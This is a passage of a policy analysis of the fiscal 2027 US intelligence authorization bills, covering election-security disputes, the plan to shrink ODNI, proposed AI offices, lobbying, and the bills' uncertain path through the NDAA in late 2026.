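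In its defense, the administration argues that election systems have real weaknesses and that finding them is part of ODNI's job. Gabbard said at a cabinet meeting in April 2025 that ODNI had evidence that hackers could exploit electronic voting systems to manipulate results, according to a letter from Sen. Padilla's office (2025). Security researchers have found flaws in voting machines for years, but a flaw is not evidence that anyone exploited it. Sen. Warner's office says that thousands of separate local systems, along with audits, make large-scale tampering very hard to hide.

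Both parties could judge all these disputes by whether the agency had specific evidence of foreign involvement before it began its work. By that standard, Republicans have a good case against intelligence reports on purely domestic extremists, and Democrats have an equally good one against using intelligence money in Fulton County unless the FBI can show such evidence. Analysis of Russian propaganda easily meets the standard, whichever party the propaganda helps.

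The test would not settle arguments about selective disclosure, since a president can release genuine foreign intelligence in a misleading way. Section 307 of the Senate bill would require the DNI and agency heads to notify Congress when they use certain powers to declassify information. The Senate committee's description of the section does not cover files that the president declassifies himself. In their July letter, House Democrats went further and asked to see any files on past elections before release, with experts available to explain them.

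### One state, one briefing a month

County election offices have small budgets and few specialists to defend them against foreign hackers. The House bill would take a modest step to help by piloting monthly cyber briefings for one state. The briefings would have to be "timely, specific, and actionable".

The federal government has withdrawn much of its earlier help. In early 2025 the administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and ended funding for a center that shared threat information with election offices. That September it stopped funding a larger center that served more than 18,000 state and local bodies, which then began charging for membership. Defense One (2026) reported that Democrats and state election officials were worried about the cuts to election programs.

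The administration wants states to take more responsibility for their own cyber defenses. It also argues that some federal election work had turned into policing Americans' speech. States know their own networks best, but they cannot intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, so they depend on the federal government for warnings about its plans.

A monthly briefing would suit early warnings better than urgent ones. If the NSA learned three months before an election that a foreign group was preparing to attack the software counties use to publish results, a briefing would give the state time to test a backup. If the group were already inside one county's network, the state would need a call that day. The pilot could therefore supplement a system of rapid alerts but not replace it.

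The bill would also require ODNI to write a strategy for sharing information with states and localities. The GAO would review current sharing, including how agencies avoid interfering with each other's work. This review could be more valuable than the pilot because it would cover more than one state. ODNI would do better to wait for the GAO's findings before finalizing the strategy.

Clayton emphasized sharing cyber threat information when senators considered his nomination. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has also discussed pilots with states, but CyberScoop found little progress by July. If either official acted before the bill passed, ODNI could begin the briefings under its existing powers and give Congress some results before lawmakers decided whether to extend the briefings.

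## The Senate bill and the path to becoming law

The House bill would give ODNI more duties, including briefing a state on cyber threats and leading a strategy for AI, while the Senate Intelligence Committee wants a smaller ODNI. The two chambers must agree on one text before any House provision can become law.

The Senate committee approved its bill, S. 4615, on 20 May 2026 by 14 votes to 3. All nine Republicans voted for it, along with four Democrats and the independent Angus King. Democrats Ron Wyden of Oregon, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Jon Ossoff of Georgia voted against it. Chairman Tom Cotton and Vice Chairman Mark Warner had written the starting text together, and the committee added 22 amendments in a single voice vote.

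### A dispute over secret activities

Wyden and Heinrich explain their votes in two sentences at the end of the Senate Intelligence Committee's report. They object to certain classified activities, to the support for those activities in the classified annex, and to a meeting that gave senators no chance to debate them.

Wyden had filed two amendments to the annex. Cotton ruled that they missed the committee's deadline, although Wyden says he submitted them five days before the meeting. When Wyden appealed, the nine Republicans voted to set the appeal aside and the other eight senators voted no. Wyden writes that he could not recall the committee ever refusing to consider an annex amendment in his more than 25 years as a member.

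Outsiders cannot judge the activities because nobody has publicly identified them. The complaint about procedure is easier to assess. Senators cannot debate the annex in public, so the committee's closed meeting is the main place to challenge it. A strict filing deadline therefore does more harm there than it would for an ordinary bill. Five of the eight senators who sided with Wyden on the appeal still voted for the bill. Ossoff gave no reasons in the report.

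Wyden also objects to a provision in the bill's public text that would end Senate confirmation for the general counsels of the CIA and ODNI and for the heads of the National Counterterrorism Center and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. The two general counsels advise on whether secret operations are legal, and a confirmation hearing is one of the few occasions when they have to answer questions in public. The committee does not defend the change in its report. Supporters could argue that confirmation often takes months and leaves acting officials in charge, but that argument is weaker for lawyers whose advice the public never sees.

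### What the Senate committee would close

Sections 302 and 303 of the Senate bill would repeal the laws behind several central bodies:

- The chief data officer works on common rules for how the agencies store, label and share data.
- The Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, which Congress created in the fiscal 2024 act, is meant to help agencies find and adopt new commercial technology.
- The Joint Intelligence Community Council brings the DNI together with the attorney general and the cabinet secretaries whose departments contain intelligence agencies.
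- The National Intelligence Management Council consists of officials who each coordinate the agencies' work on a region or a type of threat.

The same sections would end a foreign languages program and a framework for training staff across disciplines. Section 304 would move the National Intelligence University, which awards degrees in intelligence, to the Defense Department's National Defense University. The committee supports the move but sees "many unanswered questions" about whether ODNI will keep paying for staff, students and research. The DNI would have 90 days to settle them in an agreement with the new owner.

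The bill would also shift some authority to individual agencies and departments. Section 507 would have the NSA's director lead the interception of foreign communications across all the agencies, and sections 505 and 606 would create counterintelligence offices in the Treasury and Commerce Departments. But the bill would also give the DNI more than a dozen new tasks, with fewer offices to do them. These include setting up a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, listing sensitive goods that agencies could not send with Chinese or Russian shipping companies, and carrying out most of the AI reviews.

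### A smaller ODNI or a stronger one

Cotton wants the agencies to concentrate on "the collection of clandestine foreign intelligence", which he called their core mission in a joint release with Senator Mark Warner's office. In June 2025 he introduced a separate bill to cap ODNI at 650 full-time staff, when it had roughly 1,600.

ODNI does not recruit spies or intercept calls. Each of its central offices asks the agencies for plans, figures and people to attend meetings, which takes time from the agencies' other work. Many of ODNI's staff are on loan from the agencies, so a smaller office would send experienced officers back to them. The DNI also has little power to enforce the councils' decisions. If the NSA can ignore a common standard, its staff wasted their time negotiating it.

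Defenders of strong central leadership for the intelligence agencies can point to the reason Congress created the DNI. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one future September 11 hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put the two men on a watch list until late August 2001. No official had both the duty and the power to make the agencies act on what any one of them knew. The CIA's director was supposed to coordinate the other agencies, but he also ran the CIA, which competed with them for money and attention.

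The defenders' newer argument is about AI. Eighteen agencies could each use scarce experts with security clearances to test the same commercial model and reach 18 separate verdicts. No single agency has much reason to organize shared testing or to tell Congress that two others have bought the same product.

These arguments are partly about different things, because a smaller office is not necessarily a less powerful one. A few dozen people who control budget guidance could influence the agencies more than several hundred who organize meetings. The Joint Intelligence Community Council looks like the safest cut, since most of its members also meet through the National Security Council. The chief data officer would be a greater loss, because an AI system that searches several agencies' files works badly if each agency labels a person, a place or a date differently.

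The committees should be able to reconcile their positions on AI. Section 703 of the Senate bill already assigns work to the chief AI officer, so the Senate committee evidently accepts the post that the House bill would write into law. They could compromise by abolishing the post of chief data officer and giving its duties to the chief AI officer. That would leave one central post instead of two, but it would add to the workload of the chief AI officer, Allison Curran, who already has two other jobs.

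The House committee's plans for open-source intelligence could be harder to settle because they rely on a central official to collect comparable figures from every agency.

### How two bills became one law in 2025

Such disagreements usually end as they did with the last intelligence act. The Senate committee produced S. 2342 in July 2025, and the House received its own committee's bill, H.R. 5167, on 8 September. Neither passed on its own. Leaders and staff of the two committees negotiated a common text in private, and congressional leaders placed it in the NDAA as Division F.

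The two chambers did not hold a formal conference, where members from each side traditionally settle differences. Instead, the committees published an explanatory statement, which the Senate Intelligence Committee says has the same effect as one from a conference. Congressional leaders released the full NDAA text on 7 December. The House passed it on 10 December by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate on 17 December by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. President Trump signed it the next day.

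The law carried neither committee's bill number. Congress instead replaced the contents of S. 1071, a bill to remove one man's remains from a veterans' cemetery in Texas. H.R. 9624 will therefore probably not become law under its own number, even if much of its text does.

| Proposal in 2025 | Came from | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| National Counterintelligence Center with power over other agencies | House committee | Dropped |
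| Move the existing counterintelligence center from ODNI to the FBI | Senate committee | Dropped |
| Eleven sections on open-source intelligence | House committee | Dropped |
| End Senate confirmation for certain posts | Senate committee | Apparently dropped, since the committee is proposing it again |
| FBI tells Congress about counterintelligence investigations of candidates and officeholders | House committee | Kept |

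The final act also gave the CIA authority to protect its facilities in the United States from drones. In a statement from the House Intelligence Committee, Himes praised that provision and the act's encouragement of AI and biotechnology.

The proposals to move power from one agency to another failed, while a new duty to inform Congress survived. One year is weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense because agencies that stand to lose power lobby hard and each committee can reject the other's plan. The chief AI officer provision should therefore have a good chance, since the post would take little power from any agency. The House committee's limits on laboratories and universities will be harder to negotiate because they would cost particular institutions money.

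### Who lobbied

Companies and advocacy groups started trying to influence the bill early. Legis1 lists four organizations that disclosed lobbying related to it in the first quarter of 2026:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, lobbied on AI and national security.
- CrowdStrike, which sells security software, lobbied on AI and cybersecurity.
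- McAfee, another security software company, lobbied on cybersecurity.
- Varda Space Industries, which makes capsules that return to Earth from orbit, lobbied on space, defense and export controls.

That quarter ended on 31 March, seven weeks before the Senate committee voted and more than three months before Crawford introduced H.R. 9624, so the lobbyists were probably trying to shape drafts. Federal disclosure forms require them to report the issues they raised and their total income or spending for the quarter, but not which side they took or how much they spent on any one bill. The forms therefore cannot show whether the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, influenced the Senate committee's AI provisions.

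### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither chamber appears to have voted on its committee's intelligence bill. The House committee approved its bill in July. The Senate committee filed its report on 5 August, which put S. 4615 on the list of bills that Senate leaders may bring up for debate. Both bills now depend on a negotiated text and, most likely, on the NDAA, whose progress has been unusually difficult this year.

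The House Armed Services Committee approved its NDAA, H.R. 8800, by 44 votes to 12 in June. On 30 June the full House rejected the terms for debating it, 198 to 224 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Those terms would have attached a separate bill on voter eligibility. The House passed the NDAA on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). It was again tied to a voting bill, the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter identification rules on voters.

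Himes voted against the NDAA even though it is the most likely way for his own committee's bill to become law. He called the NDAA a "blank check" for an illegal war and objected to the voting rules (Office of Jim Himes, 2026). He also said he wanted a bipartisan version, so his vote does not suggest that he opposes the intelligence provisions.

The war he meant began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran without authorization from Congress. It has also held up the Senate's NDAA, S. 4784. On 14 July a motion to begin work on the bill failed because its 50 to 46 vote fell short of the required three-fifths majority, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). NOTUS's *Senate Democrats Filibuster Defense Bill to Protest Iran War and Budget Hike* reports that Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said his party would not take up an NDAA without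 a serious discussion of the war. Majority Leader John Thune kept open the option of a second vote, but Legis1 found that the Senate had taken no further step by 1 September.

The war was still the main obstacle in late November. Political Wire's *Republicans Weigh Limits On Trump's Iran War* (2026) quotes a CNN report that senators from both parties were discussing a trade. Congress would cut off money for future offensive operations against Iran, and the Pentagon would get tens of billions of dollars it says it urgently needs. Such a deal would also remove the Democrats' main objection to the NDAA.

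Republicans have considered passing Pentagon funding without Democratic votes, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Republicans Reckon with Iran War Funding Quagmire* (2026). That approach would not help the intelligence bill much, because the special procedure for party-line budget bills lets senators strike provisions that have little to do with the budget. A provision creating a chief AI officer would be easy to strike.

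No agreed text of the NDAA or the intelligence act seems to have appeared by early December. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists House documents but no compromise with the Senate. In its summary of the defense spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee still cites S. 4784 as the basis for the military pay raise. The chief AI officer, the extra access to frontier models and the larger role for the NSA's AI Security Center therefore remain proposals from one House committee.

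Congress still has some time. The Congressional Research Service calculates that since fiscal year 1977, defense authorization acts have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began. For fiscal 2027, that would be mid-November. Last year's act became law 78 days after the fiscal year began. The fiscal 2021 act became law on 1 January 2021, two days before that Congress ended, after both chambers overrode Trump's veto.

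This year's bill also faces a veto threat. Lee reported in July that Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, and that Senate Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes to pass it. A temporary funding law has since taken effect despite the threat.

That law expires on 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), stamped 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. None of the amendment's nine division headings mentions intelligence or defense policy. Temporary funding laws usually hold agencies to about the previous year's rate of spending and stop the Defense Department from starting new programs. An extension would probably delay a large increase in AI spending until at least March, even if the intelligence act passed in December.

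### If nothing passes before January

This Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. If this one does, the agencies would keep working under existing law, as they did when Congress passed no intelligence authorization act for almost six years after 2004. ODNI would keep its chief AI officer under Haines's directive.

Passing the act later would push back most of its deadlines, because they run from the day it becomes law. For example, the report on AI in lethal targeting that the Senate bill requires would be due in June 2027 if the act became law in December 2026, but not until November 2027 if it became law the following May.

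The new Congress could introduce the same text under a new number and pass it within months. Congress did roughly that in 2017, when the intelligence act for that fiscal year became law in May as part of a large spending bill, after the previous Congress had failed to finish it. Spending bills also carried the acts for fiscal years 2021 and 2022, and the NDAA carried the next four. A spending deadline in March 2027 would give the committees another chance to attach the act to a spending bill.

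Democrats will control both houses by then, and Himes and Warner are the obvious candidates to lead the two intelligence committees. Wyden's amendments on whistleblowers and location data, which each failed by one vote, would then probably pass. The House committee would also be more likely to adopt Krishnamoorthi's proposal to keep intelligence money out of the Fulton County investigation. The plan to end Senate confirmation for four officials would be less likely to succeed.

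The chief AI officer position would probably return in any new bill, since both parties have supported it. The restrictions on laboratories and universities are less certain to return, since their main supporters in the House are Republicans. Trump would still have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto.

The election result gives Democrats some reason to wait for a better bill, but waiting would mean going without provisions they want in the current bills, such as protection for analysts who study foreign influence on elections, labels on AI output used in targeting, and continued intelligence support for Ukraine. Republicans have more reason to settle now, particularly on the Senate bill's limits on domestic intelligence work, because they cannot count on the next majority to keep those limits.
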